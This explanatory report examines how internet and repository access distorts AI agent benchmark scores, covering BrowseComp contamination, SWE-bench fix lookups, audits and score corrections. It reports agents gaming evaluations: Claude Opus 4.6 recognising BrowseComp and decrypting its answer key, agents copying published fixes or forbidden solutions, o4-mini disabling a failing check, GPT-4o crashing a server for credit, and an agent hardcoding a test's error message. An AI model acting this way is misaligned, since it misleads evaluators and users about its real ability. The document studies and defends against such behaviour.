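A search engine can also fail during the test. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a BrowseComp run in which GPT-5 agents sent 17,125 different queries to Brave, which failed on 35.1% of them. The harness passed the failed queries to two other providers, which answered nearly all of them. A harness that used only Brave would have returned nothing for about a third of the queries, but a leaderboard could list both systems as "GPT-5 with web search".

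A BrowseComp score also depends on the number of agents. In Anthropic's team set-up, a coordinating agent with no tools assigns work to subagents, which search and read pages. A table in R&D World (2026), drawn from the developers' own reports, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly ties with GPT-5.5 as a single agent and leads it by four points as a team. A team has the same permission to use the web as a single agent, but it can open many more pages.

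### How much can models answer from memory?

A model may know the answer to a BrowseComp question before it searches, because the questions and the facts behind them are public. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by giving six models the questions but no tools. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4% right.

These figures are higher than single-try scores would be, because each model had four tries at each question and needed only one correct answer. With search, MiniMax scored 73.0% by this measure but averaged 60.4% on single tries, so its closed-book average must also be well below 44.5%. The models also ran under different settings. The testers switched off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning for the closed-book test, which may have lowered its score.

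A correct closed-book answer can come from wide general knowledge or from having seen the question in training. The paper emphasises general knowledge and argues that models can answer even questions that never leaked. General knowledge may explain most of the models' results, but MiniMax's looks suspicious. It is the smallest open-weight model in the study, yet it answered about twice as many questions as models three to seven times its size. Larger models usually know more, so MiniMax may have trained on BrowseComp questions or on material derived from them, though the experiment can't confirm this or rule it out.

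Search still helped every model whose gain the paper reports. It added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's final score was about three points lower. A BrowseComp score combines what a model already knows with what it can find, and the mix can differ greatly between models with similar scores.

### What happens when the evidence is missing?

The researchers next let the agents search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. They used the documents from BrowseComp-Plus, which come with labels showing which ones contain evidence for each question. The agents could search as usual but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. These are the shares of questions that each model answered correctly at least once in four tries:

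| Model | No tools (%) | Search with the evidence removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

All six models did worse with a useless search engine than with none. According to the paper, this happens because agents think of a likely answer first and use search mainly to confirm it. When they find no confirmation, they drop answers that were right.

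The agents' search records give this some support. More than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a page it had read. When an agent retrieved a document with the needed evidence, it used that evidence within the next three steps less than a third of the time. But good human researchers also search by testing guesses, so a query that starts from a guess is not a sign of cheating or poor searching.

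The instructions may explain part of the drop. In the closed-book test, the researchers told the models to commit to their best guess. In their standard instructions for search agents, they tell the agents to check carefully across several sources. An agent that follows those instructions has a good reason to abandon a guess that no page supports. The comparison would be fairer if both groups got the same advice about guessing.

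### Questions about the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The researchers took these facts from databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. For one question, the annotator started from the database entry for an eight-minute film released in March 2026, asked for the film's title, and described its two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method from the 1970s.

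Reviewers tried to replace each recent source with an older page and discarded the question if they succeeded. They also discarded any question that at least one of three people could solve within half an hour. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

With search, all 11 models that the researchers tested scored lower than on BrowseComp, by between 14 and 36 points. The scores here are averages over four tries:

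| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The researchers had people attempt questions from both sets using web search. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, which makes memory, rather than harder questions, a likely cause of much of the drop.

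Memory may not explain the whole drop in scores on the new set. MiniMax answered almost twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as GLM 5.1, yet lost slightly fewer points. Some agents may also have found leaked BrowseComp answers on the web, which would not help them on new questions. People may be better than agents at using the kinds of pages that carry recent news.

The paper also concludes, on weaker evidence, that BrowseComp rankings don't reliably predict rankings on the new set. The rank correlation is 0.74 between the two benchmarks and 0.87 between BrowseComp and a Chinese benchmark of the same type, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only 11 models, that difference could be due to chance. The same three models lead both BrowseComp and the new set, and much of the reordering comes from one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which rises from last place to sixth.

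Recent questions also become less reliable as tests of search, because newer models may have learned the answers in training. Claude Fable 5.1's training data already covers the months these facts came from. Models can be kept from answering from memory only if someone keeps writing new questions, and then models tested at different times will have answered different ones.

### Claude Opus 4.6 finds the answer key

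In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had taken 11 of its 1,266 BrowseComp answers from material about the benchmark. Nine of these came from ordinary leaks, the same kind of search-time contamination already seen with Humanity's Last Exam. In the other two cases, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key.

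The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened. The model first searched for the answer as intended, in one case using about 30 million tokens across 12 languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred from the question's odd specificity that it probably came from a benchmark, and went through the benchmarks it knew of until it identified BrowseComp. BrowseComp's creators had published the answers in encrypted form, but the information needed to decrypt them was also public, so the model wrote a program to decrypt them. It then confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search in one case and submitted it directly in the other.

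Opus 4.6 tried the same approach on 16 more tasks and failed, for example because a website required a login or the model's tools couldn't read the file. In total, it searched for the answer key on 18 of the 1,266 tasks, or 1.4%. In four cases, searching for the key replaced searching for the real answer and the model never gave a usable one, so looking for the key can lower a score as well as raise it.

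Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. Correcting for all 11 answers changed the team's score by only about a quarter of a point. But the case shows a weakness in blocklists. Even if a tester blocks the pages known to contain an answer, an agent that can write and run programs may be able to recover it from files that look harmless to a filter.

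Anthropic found that 0.87% of the team's answers and 0.24% of a single agent's drew on benchmark material. These rates include ordinary leaks, so they don't measure how often the model recognised the test. A team might well have a higher rate, since it reads more pages and has more chances to find a leak. But the rates are based on only 11 cases for the team and three for the single agent. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

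### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed collection

A benchmark can give every agent the same pages to search by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus this way. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for replacements where the evidence was incomplete. The final benchmark kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

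The researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the results as distractors, because a collection of only useful pages would be too easy to search. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. The average question has about six documents that contain evidence and 76 distractors.

Because the documents stay the same, a tester can change the model and the search engine separately. Chen and colleagues compared several search programs, including BM25, an older method that looks for words shared by the query and the document, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that looks for similar meaning. The models date from 2025:

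| Model | No search (%) | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen's search engine raised every model's score and more than doubled those of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. It also moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from ahead of those two models to behind them. A leaderboard that mixed the two engines could rank GPT-4.1 above gpt-oss-120B, even though gpt-oss-120B scores higher whenever both use the same engine.

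In another test, GPT-4.1 didn't need to search because it was given all the documents with evidence for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. Nearly all of the difficulty for this model was therefore in finding the right pages rather than working out the answer from them. This supports the claim that BrowseComp tests searching, at least for models that don't already know the answers.

Even with a fixed collection, agents can answer from memory. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp, because both did much better than the other models without search. Access can also vary in how much of each document an agent can read. In the main tests, the agents saw only the first 512 or so tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Two BrowseComp-Plus scores are comparable only if the agents used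 the same search engine and the same reading tool.

The collection is also much easier to search than the web. It contains about a hundred thousand documents, and the researchers chose all of them with these questions in mind. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search on the live web, ten points less than with Qwen's search on the fixed collection. To test the effect of size, Chen and colleagues added nearly ten million unrelated web pages. The score of Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen's search. The larger collection didn't change their conclusions about which systems were better, but an agent's score on the small collection probably overestimates how well it would do on a larger one.

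The benchmark omits some kinds of research. The researchers left out 42 questions that required measuring distances on Google Maps, as well as questions that relied on pages they could not download. The documents contain only text, so agents don't have to handle interactive pages, images or video. Because o3 suggested the first set of evidence pages, the collection may favour sources that OpenAI's models find easily.

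*CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with a larger collection of 553 million web documents, which other researchers had assembled without these questions in mind. Searching it is closer to searching the real web, though the collection still leaves out pages that change or respond to the user.

### RetroSearch and its stored pages

RetroSearch keeps more of the ordinary web by storing copies of pages and serving them through an imitation of Google. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) built it for the 89 research tasks in their *Deep Research Bench*, such as finding the original source of a claim or compiling a list of cybersecurity incidents. They downloaded thousands of pages for each task, and more than 100,000 for some.

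RetroSearch runs a live Google search for each query an agent sends. It then removes every result for which it has no stored copy, writes new extracts from the stored pages and returns the list in Google's format. An agent that opens a result gets the stored copy. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores on its *DeepResearchBench* page, explains that this keeps conditions consistent for models tested at different times.

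The conditions are not completely fixed, however, because Google still ranks the results. A page that Google no longer lists will not appear, even if RetroSearch has a copy. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the live ranking could influence agents but assume the effect is small.

They tested 11 agents on both the live web and the stored pages, scoring each from 0 to 1. These are seven of them:

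| Agent | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Scores averaged about 0.03 lower on stored pages than on the live web, and nine of the 11 agents did worse. The strong agents still ranked near the top and the weak ones near the bottom, which is reasonable evidence that RetroSearch can separate them. It is less reliable for ranking agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was fourth on the live web and tied for first on the stored pages. With 89 tasks and two runs of each, chance could account for some of these changes. The comparison used Deep Research Bench's tasks, so it doesn't show how closely stored pages would reproduce live scores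 on BrowseComp.

The missing pages can make a task harder or easier. If RetroSearch has no copy of a page with essential information, every agent may fail. If it lacks pages with wrong or outdated information, agents have fewer chances to be misled. Bosse and colleagues consider this second kind of gap harder to avoid, because they can predict where the right answer is but not all the places where an agent might be misled. An agent with an unusual but sensible plan may also need pages that nobody thought to save.

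With RetroSearch, agents also avoid some problems of the live web, such as websites that are down or block automated visitors. They can read the stored pages but can't click buttons or fill in forms. Commercial research products could not use the stored pages, so the researchers had to test them on the live web. They also dropped about a quarter of the tasks for those products, because those tasks required blocking a website that contained the answer.

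Stored pages become outdated as new models are trained on more recent data. A new model's training data may include facts that an older model had to look up, even though both receive the same pages. Bosse and colleagues therefore expect to make new copies periodically and rerun the whole benchmark.

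## When is looking up a solution a fault in the measurement?

On BrowseComp, finding the answer on the web is the task. On SWE-bench, many testers call it cheating. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Readers take a SWE-bench score as evidence of a particular ability, namely working out how to repair a bug.
2. A score is good evidence of an ability only if a system needs that ability to succeed.
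3. A system that can open the published fix does not need to work out the repair.

If all three are true, open access makes the score weaker evidence of repair ability, even though the patches are correct and the tests grade them properly.

Not every reader takes the score as evidence of repair ability. "Resolving GitHub issues" could mean working out a repair or delivering one by any means, and looking up the fix is not a fault under the second meaning. According to Executive Gov, draft guidance from CAISI asks evaluators to begin by stating which ability they want to measure and how they will use the result. But the score matters because readers use it to predict how an agent will do on new bugs, which, unlike the kernS bug, have no published fix to look up.

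The second premise comes from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which calls a benchmark's protocol valid only if success still requires the intended ability. Taken literally, this is too strict. A system can guess some of the multiple-choice answers in Humanity's Last Exam, but the exam is still informative because guessing adds few points. A leak that agents rarely use also adds few points, so it does little harm.

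Shao and colleagues judge an individual run by whether the agent used the answers available to it. In one task from AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, the agent had to write a fast program for joining tables of data, and it could have read the expected results in a folder. The agent ignored the folder and wrote a genuine program, so they don't treat its score as misleading. They would still move the expected results out of reach, because a later agent might read them.

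The third premise is mostly right. Finding the right pull request and applying its changes takes some skill, but an agent can do both without understanding why kernS crashed. However, an agent that copies a fix may also have been able to write one, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.8 lost far fewer points in Cursor's reruns than its number of lookups would suggest. A run with a copied fix therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have written one itself.

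### Programmers look things up too

Programmers need to search the web and read a project's history to do their job well, and many companies let their agents do both. A test that blocks these resources might therefore measure a skill that nobody uses, and it could rank agents wrongly by ignoring how well they use documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* partly agrees. It says that full internet access may be necessary for some tasks, or may be the most realistic way to find the best a model can do, and that rules forbidding legitimate strategies also distort the result.

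A published fix differs from the other things a programmer looks up because it doesn't exist when the bug is new. The Python manual and last year's fix for a similar bug help with new bugs as well as old ones. As CAISI puts it, an agent fixing real software can't "peek ahead" to see how somebody else solved the problem, so an agent that does well by finding published fixes will lose that advantage on new work.

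*DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, acknowledges that internet access can be valuable for such agents in ordinary use. But in 31% of runs on an earlier version, agents retrieved the pull request the task was based on, even though the testers had tried to disguise where the tasks came from. The current version therefore allows connections only to the companies that provide the models.

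The reply is weaker when a fix does exist in ordinary work, as it often does in software security. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow et al., 2026) reports that 94% of the vulnerabilities that Snyk, a security company, finds in its customers' projects have a known fixed version, but that customers have resolved only about 10%. Each of its 307 tasks asks an agent to upgrade a vulnerable package without breaking the project that uses it. Finding the release that contains the fix is only part of the job. Installing the version that Snyk recommended, with no other changes, passed 46.9% of the tasks, because many projects also needed changes to their own code or to other packages. Looking up a released fix is therefore legitimate in *VulnBump*, although it is a fault in SWE-bench.

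The reply justifies keeping the published fix from the agent, but not closing the whole network, which also takes away the manual. Jain prefers tasks from private repositories partly because they have no public fix to find, so an agent can use its tools as it would at work. But outsiders can't inspect those tasks or rerun the test.

### Where to draw the line

CAISI judges a suspicious source by whether the agent would have access to it in the setting that the benchmark imitates. This test gives a clear answer for the Python manual and the merged fix, but three other cases are harder to decide.

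Suppose a bug report links to a discussion in which a maintainer explains the cause and suggests a change. If the maintainer wrote this before the fix, the original programmer could have read it, so the agent may read it too, although it makes the task easier. If the maintainer wrote it after the fix, it describes the solution and the agent should not see it. The page today may show both kinds of comment, so a tester would need a copy saved before the fix. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tests whether an index of the code helps agents, uses the simpler method of removing links in the task description that could lead the agent to the fix. The agent then also loses any useful earlier comments on those pages.

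Whether an agent may use a newer version of a package depends on whose job it is doing. A SymPy maintainer who receives a new bug report can't install a fixed version, because nobody has written the fix yet. A programmer whose project only uses SymPy should usually check for an upgrade first. SWE-bench gives the agent the maintainer's job, so reading the newer version is a fault in the measurement.

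Agents can sometimes find newer versions of a package even without network access. *AuraForge* (2026) reports that agents asked to rebuild part of a package found the original code in copies already installed on the machine, including one that belonged to the agent's own harness.

An agent may also come across the fix by accident. Programmers routinely list recent changes to a file before they edit it, and in a repository with future commits that list may include the fix. Gupta and colleagues propose giving the agent all history up to the base commit and nothing later. *SWE-Time* (2026) applies a similar cutoff to tasks that would be impossible without the history. The agent receives a report that something has stopped working and can inspect, build and test earlier versions of the code to find the change that broke it.

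Even a strict cutoff leaves some doubtful cases. *Code Isn't Memory* deleted the fix and everything later, then audited 386 runs and counted five more as leaks because the agent had opened an older commit that changed one of the same files as the fix. This seems too strict, since the original programmer had those commits too and a change to the same file need not reveal the fix. If an older commit did contain the fix, perhaps because someone had made it and later undone it, reading that commit would still be realistic, but the task would be a poor test of diagnosis.

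For other tasks the cutoff is too lenient. *AuraForge* uses tasks in which testers remove an existing feature and the agent must rewrite it. The feature's history is older than the starting point, so a rule based on dates would let the agent read it, but a programmer writing a new feature has no such history. Hiding only the commits with the original code did not work, because several developers had built each feature over many commits and agents used the ones that remained, so the testers deleted the whole history. A date cutoff is a convenient approximation for real bug fixes, but when testers construct the task themselves, it is better to base access on what a programmer would have in the realistic setting.

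### From an available shortcut to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues describe a benchmark protocol as four parts, P = {E, I, S, V}. E is the environment the agent works in, I is the information flow (what the agent can see and find out), S is the scoring function, and V is verification, the evidence that the agent earned its points in the intended way. For the kernS task, E is the sandbox, I includes any web pages and history the agent can access, and S is the set of tests. The tests show that a patch works but not where it came from, so V needs other evidence, such as a transcript audit.

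A shortcut spoils a score only when the protocol makes it available ("expose"), the agent uses it ("exploit"), and the grader gives credit that readers will mistake for the intended ability ("mislead"). If an agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it, or copies a wrong answer that earns no points, the score isn't inflated. A score can also be wrong when the agent hasn't exploited anything. In one case, an agent read a book chapter it had to summarise and stopped without writing anything, but a faulty grader gave it full marks.

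The size of the distortion is the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. This resembles the access gap, but the two can differ. Suppose an agent scores 70 with the network open, 50 when it can read documentation but not the published fixes, and 45 with the network closed. G is 20 points and the access gap is 25. The other five points are the value of the documentation, which the agent would also have on new work.

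Removing only the future commits comes closer to measuring G than closing everything does. *Claw-SWE-Bench* did this for eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual with the harness held fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, and no model improved. The smaller drops could be due to chance. The drops may understate G if the agents could still find fixes some other way.

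### The audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues then audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks with a program called HackDetect. It selects suspicious passages from each run and gives them to a language model, usually GPT-5.5, together with the task's rules, the submitted work and the score. The model must point to evidence for each step from the available shortcut to the credited result. A second stage checks that the cited files and events exist. These are eight of the groups they audited:

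| Benchmark | Runs audited | Flagged (%) | Chosen because they looked suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0 | No |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 9.4 | Yes |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5 | No |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 1.0 | No |
| Hy-SWE Max | 300 | 0 | No |

The highest figure comes from Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of research problems, where agents often found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. That figure is a share of the 494 successful runs. There were 960 attempts in total, so the 331 flagged runs are about a third of all attempts. AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks with a shortcut available, including tasks the agent solved honestly, so it doesn't support the paper's summary, which presents the figure as evidence of reward hacking.

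Five groups, including all three from the SWE-bench family, contain only runs that already looked suspicious, so their percentages don't measure how common lookups are on those benchmarks. Even for suspicious runs, the SWE-bench Pro figure is surprisingly low, especially since most of the audited runs came from Claude Opus 4.8, which Jain found had retrieved the fix in most of its Pro runs. The two audits may have covered runs with different access rules, and HackDetect may have missed some lookups.

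On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied its source (a recall of 0.76) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. It left out the other three runs, in which the agent had no tools and recalled the answer from memory. Yet in an AutoLab task on designing a sorting method, Shao and colleagues count an agent's use of a well-known published design as misleading, though the agent may have recalled that design from memory too. An audit of everything that makes a task too easy would count recall from memory, but an audit of access alone would not.

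G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the five cases where it could be calculated. Only the lowest, from Frontier Science, concerns looking up an answer. In that case, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. The agents themselves determined which group each run fell into, so this is weaker evidence than a rerun with the source blocked. All five are also selected cases, whereas Cursor's 14-point gap for Opus 4.8 is an average over a whole benchmark.

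### A run can mislead without breaking a rule

In one of the flagged SWE-bench Pro runs, the agent had to add a feature to Open Library, an online book catalogue, for importing book records from a database. The task's name contained the identifier of the public commit with the solution. The agent downloaded the project's public repository, searched its history and copied the finished files. No explicit rule forbade this, and the patch was correct. But a reader would take the score to mean that the agent had designed and written the feature.

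NIST's *Background*, from the agency that houses CAISI, explains that looking up a solution, even with permission, is a fault in the measurement if it defeats what the evaluator meant to test. This holds even if the model broke no instruction and didn't realise that anyone would object. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise a model that keeps to the spirit of the task. If two agents are equally able, the one that declines to open the published fix gets the lower score.

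Explicit rules don't reliably stop agents from looking up solutions. In the runs that *AuraForge* analysed, the instructions forbade agents to retrieve the original solution, but the testers left the history and the network open. Agents retrieved it in 16% of 5,174 runs across 26 combinations of agent and model, and in up to 40% of runs for one model. This disobedience matters to anyone who relies on agents to follow instructions, but the same retrievals would have inflated the score just as much if the instructions had not forbidden them.

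### Finding the solution and fooling the grader

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases in CAISI's logs into two categories. In solution contamination, an agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, an agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the task.

The logs contain clear examples of both. One case of solution contamination occurred on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 found a walkthrough online and submitted the string printed there. On a SWE-bench Verified task, a check in the program was failing because of duplicate entries. o4-mini disabled the check instead of removing the duplicates, and the tests passed. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specified security flaw, GPT-4o took the server down by flooding it with random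 data, and the grader accepted this as a successful attack.

An agent that copies a SWE-bench fix does repair the bug, so its score is misleading only if users expect the agent to do as well on a bug that nobody has fixed. If an agent instead switches off a program's safety check, the program is still broken, and the score is wrong even for that task.

The remedies differ too. Blocking network access would have stopped GPT-5 from reading the walkthrough, but o4-mini didn't need the network to disable a check. Better tests would catch what o4-mini did, but they would always pass a copied fix. An agent can also use a lookup to game the grader. In one run that Jain describes, the agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code, so it didn't need the real fix.

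Grader gaming was the larger problem in CAISI's logs. At least 4.8% of runs on CVE-Bench and 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified succeeded through grader gaming, compared with at least 0.3% on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified through solution contamination. The models in those logs are now old, and the Cybench figure in particular may be a poor guide to current ones. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) audited 1,518 Cybench runs by 22 models and concluded that agents routinely cheat on cybersecurity benchmarks, inflating their scores far beyond their real ability.

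### What closing access costs

Agents in CAISI's tests used the internet most often to install software packages. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, so the tester has to supply every package that a legitimate solution might need. For cybersecurity tests, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had also consulted manuals and a public database of factored numbers for legitimate reasons.

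Bug reports that rely on links or images can lose part of their meaning offline. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledged this loss when it banned all web fetching from its coding tests in April 2026, but judged, without measuring, that the risk of leaking the solution outweighed it. An agent that fails on such a report may have been unable to write the repair, or it may never have seen the screenshot that showed what was wrong.

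The ban on two git commands for reading history is harder to defend. It blocks useful older commits and may not hide the later ones that contain the solution, since an agent can switch to another branch and read the repaired files without either command. Deleting the later commits would protect the solution better and let the agent keep using the older ones.

Benchmark designers often leave these decisions to whoever runs the test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocks access at the network level. Even a closed network does not always prevent copying. In the earlier version of *DoGBench*, a further 6% of runs copied from the records of other agents that had worked on the same machine.

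Testers may also have to rewrite the instructions. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents to use only the information and files provided, which ruled out downloading the target program's source code. Human security researchers routinely do this, so CAISI now lets agents download and study the source code, but not look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. This rule separates ordinary research from looking up the answer more precisely than a closed network could. But both kinds of material may be on the same website, so CAISI recommends checking transcripts to enforce such rules. It found that the clearer instructions also reduced the number of honest runs its review tool flagged by mistake.

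## Can a score be corrected for a different access condition?

To compare an open-network score with a closed-network one, a reader might try to subtract the points that came from lookups. A tester can do this by auditing the transcripts and counting every retrieved answer as wrong, by rerunning only the affected tasks with the source blocked, or by rerunning the whole benchmark under the stricter rule.

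These methods can give very different results for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's ordinary harness, or about 637 of the 731 tasks. Jain's audit found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. If those successful runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, counting the roughly 401 tasks with retrieved fixes as failures leaves about 236 successes, a score of about 32%. The model scored 73.0% when Cursor reran everything with the history and network closed.

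Dan and colleagues met the same problem while revising SWE-bench Pro. A frontier model, which they don't name, had copied the real fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, 237 of those successes held up and 114 did not. The table compares the deductions for both models and for a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on BrowseComp:

| System and benchmark | Deduction if retrieved answers count as wrong (points) | Deduction after a rerun (points) | What the testers reran |
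|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 54.9 | 14.1 | All tasks |
| Unnamed model, SWE-bench Pro | 48.0 | 15.6 | Tasks with copied fixes |
| Opus 4.6 team, BrowseComp | 0.87 | 0.24 | Questions with leaked answers |

### Many retrieved answers were within the model's ability

Let r be the share of all tasks that an agent passed with a retrieved answer, and q the share of those tasks that it would have passed anyway. The number of points that retrieval added is then

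r × (1 − q).

Counting every retrieved answer as wrong assumes that q is zero, meaning that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks itself, while leaving the score unchanged assumes that q is one. A transcript audit can estimate r, but estimating q requires a rerun.

For the unnamed model, q was 237 out of 351, or 68%. For Opus 4.8, we can roughly estimate q by assuming that the model again solved the 236 tasks it had solved without retrieving the fix. The other 298 successes in the rerun would then have come from the 401 tasks with retrieved fixes, so q would be about 74%. The true figure could be somewhat different because results also vary by chance between runs.

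Some of the lost answers may also come from unfair tests, like the one in the Mac application task, that reject a reasonable repair.

Other tasks are much harder without the retrieved answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes one such task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Agents had to reconstruct a machine-readable description of an industrial robot arm, and three models passed by downloading an existing one. After the testers blocked the network, each model got three new attempts, and one of the nine succeeded.

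### Two corrections in one system card

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector found more answers taken from material about the benchmark. Anthropic marked three of the single agent's answers wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team of agents, it updated the blocklist and reran the eleven affected questions. The team got eight right again, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

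Both scores fell by 0.24 points, although the team had eleven flagged answers and the single agent had three. If Anthropic had marked all eleven wrong, the team would have scored 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have shrunk from 2.8 points to 2.2. If Anthropic had rerun the single agent's three questions, as it did the team's, the lead would have been between 2.6 and 2.8 points. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its other single-agent scores may still include leaked answers.

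The choice of method matters little when cheating is rare. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, tested 14 models in 2,912 runs. A run scored zero if the model had cheated intentionally and the exploit reached the graded work. This rule changed only eight scores, because the other cheating runs had already scored zero. Restoring the original scores would not change any model's rank.

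Zero is not always the right replacement for the score of a run flagged for cheating. In PostTrainBench, where an agent tries to improve a base model through further training, a flagged run receives the untrained base model's score, as if the agent had done nothing. On SWE-bench, an agent that does nothing fails the task, so this rule would give the same result as assigning zero.

### Discarding the affected runs

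CAISI suggests that evaluators discard rule-breaking runs if they are rare and automatically mark them as failures if they are common. Discarding a run removes it from both the successes and the total. For Opus 4.8, discarding the 401 successful lookups would leave 236 successes in 330 runs, or 71.5%, which is close to the 73.0% from the full rerun.

That agreement is partly luck. Jain's figures for all 731 runs imply that the model also retrieved the fix in roughly 16 to 81 runs that failed. The range depends on how many runs used both the web and the repository's history. Discarding those runs too would raise the score to between 75% and 95%. The remaining tasks also aren't a fair sample of the benchmark, because the agent chose which fixes to look up.

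Marking common violations as failures suits CAISI's purpose of keeping models from raising their scores by ignoring a stated rule. But as an estimate of what the model could do without lookups, this method is least accurate when lookups are common. At 32%, it would have put Opus 4.8 about 41 points below its score in the restricted harness.

### Rerunning only some of the tasks

A partial rerun takes less compute than a full one and can leave the rest of the web open, so the agent keeps its access to documentation. But it depends on the audit to find the affected tasks. If the tester reruns only tasks that passed, the correction can lower the score but never raise it, even though an agent that failed after spending its time searching for the fix might have solved the task with the network closed.

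Dan and colleagues cite an experiment from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version of the benchmark. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. A tester who reran only the passes would have missed those 15, which amount to about two percentage points on 731 tasks. The 15 also help in judging how much of the drop was due to chance, because about as many tasks should have changed in each direction if blocking the leaks had made no difference.

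Blocking the source an agent used may not be enough, because the agent can find the same information elsewhere. Luo and colleagues removed the fix from the history of one SWE-bench Pro repository and checked that the earlier agent's commands no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained in another part of the image, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the testers deleted that copy, two models made further attempts. None of these reached the hidden material, and one solved the task legitimately.

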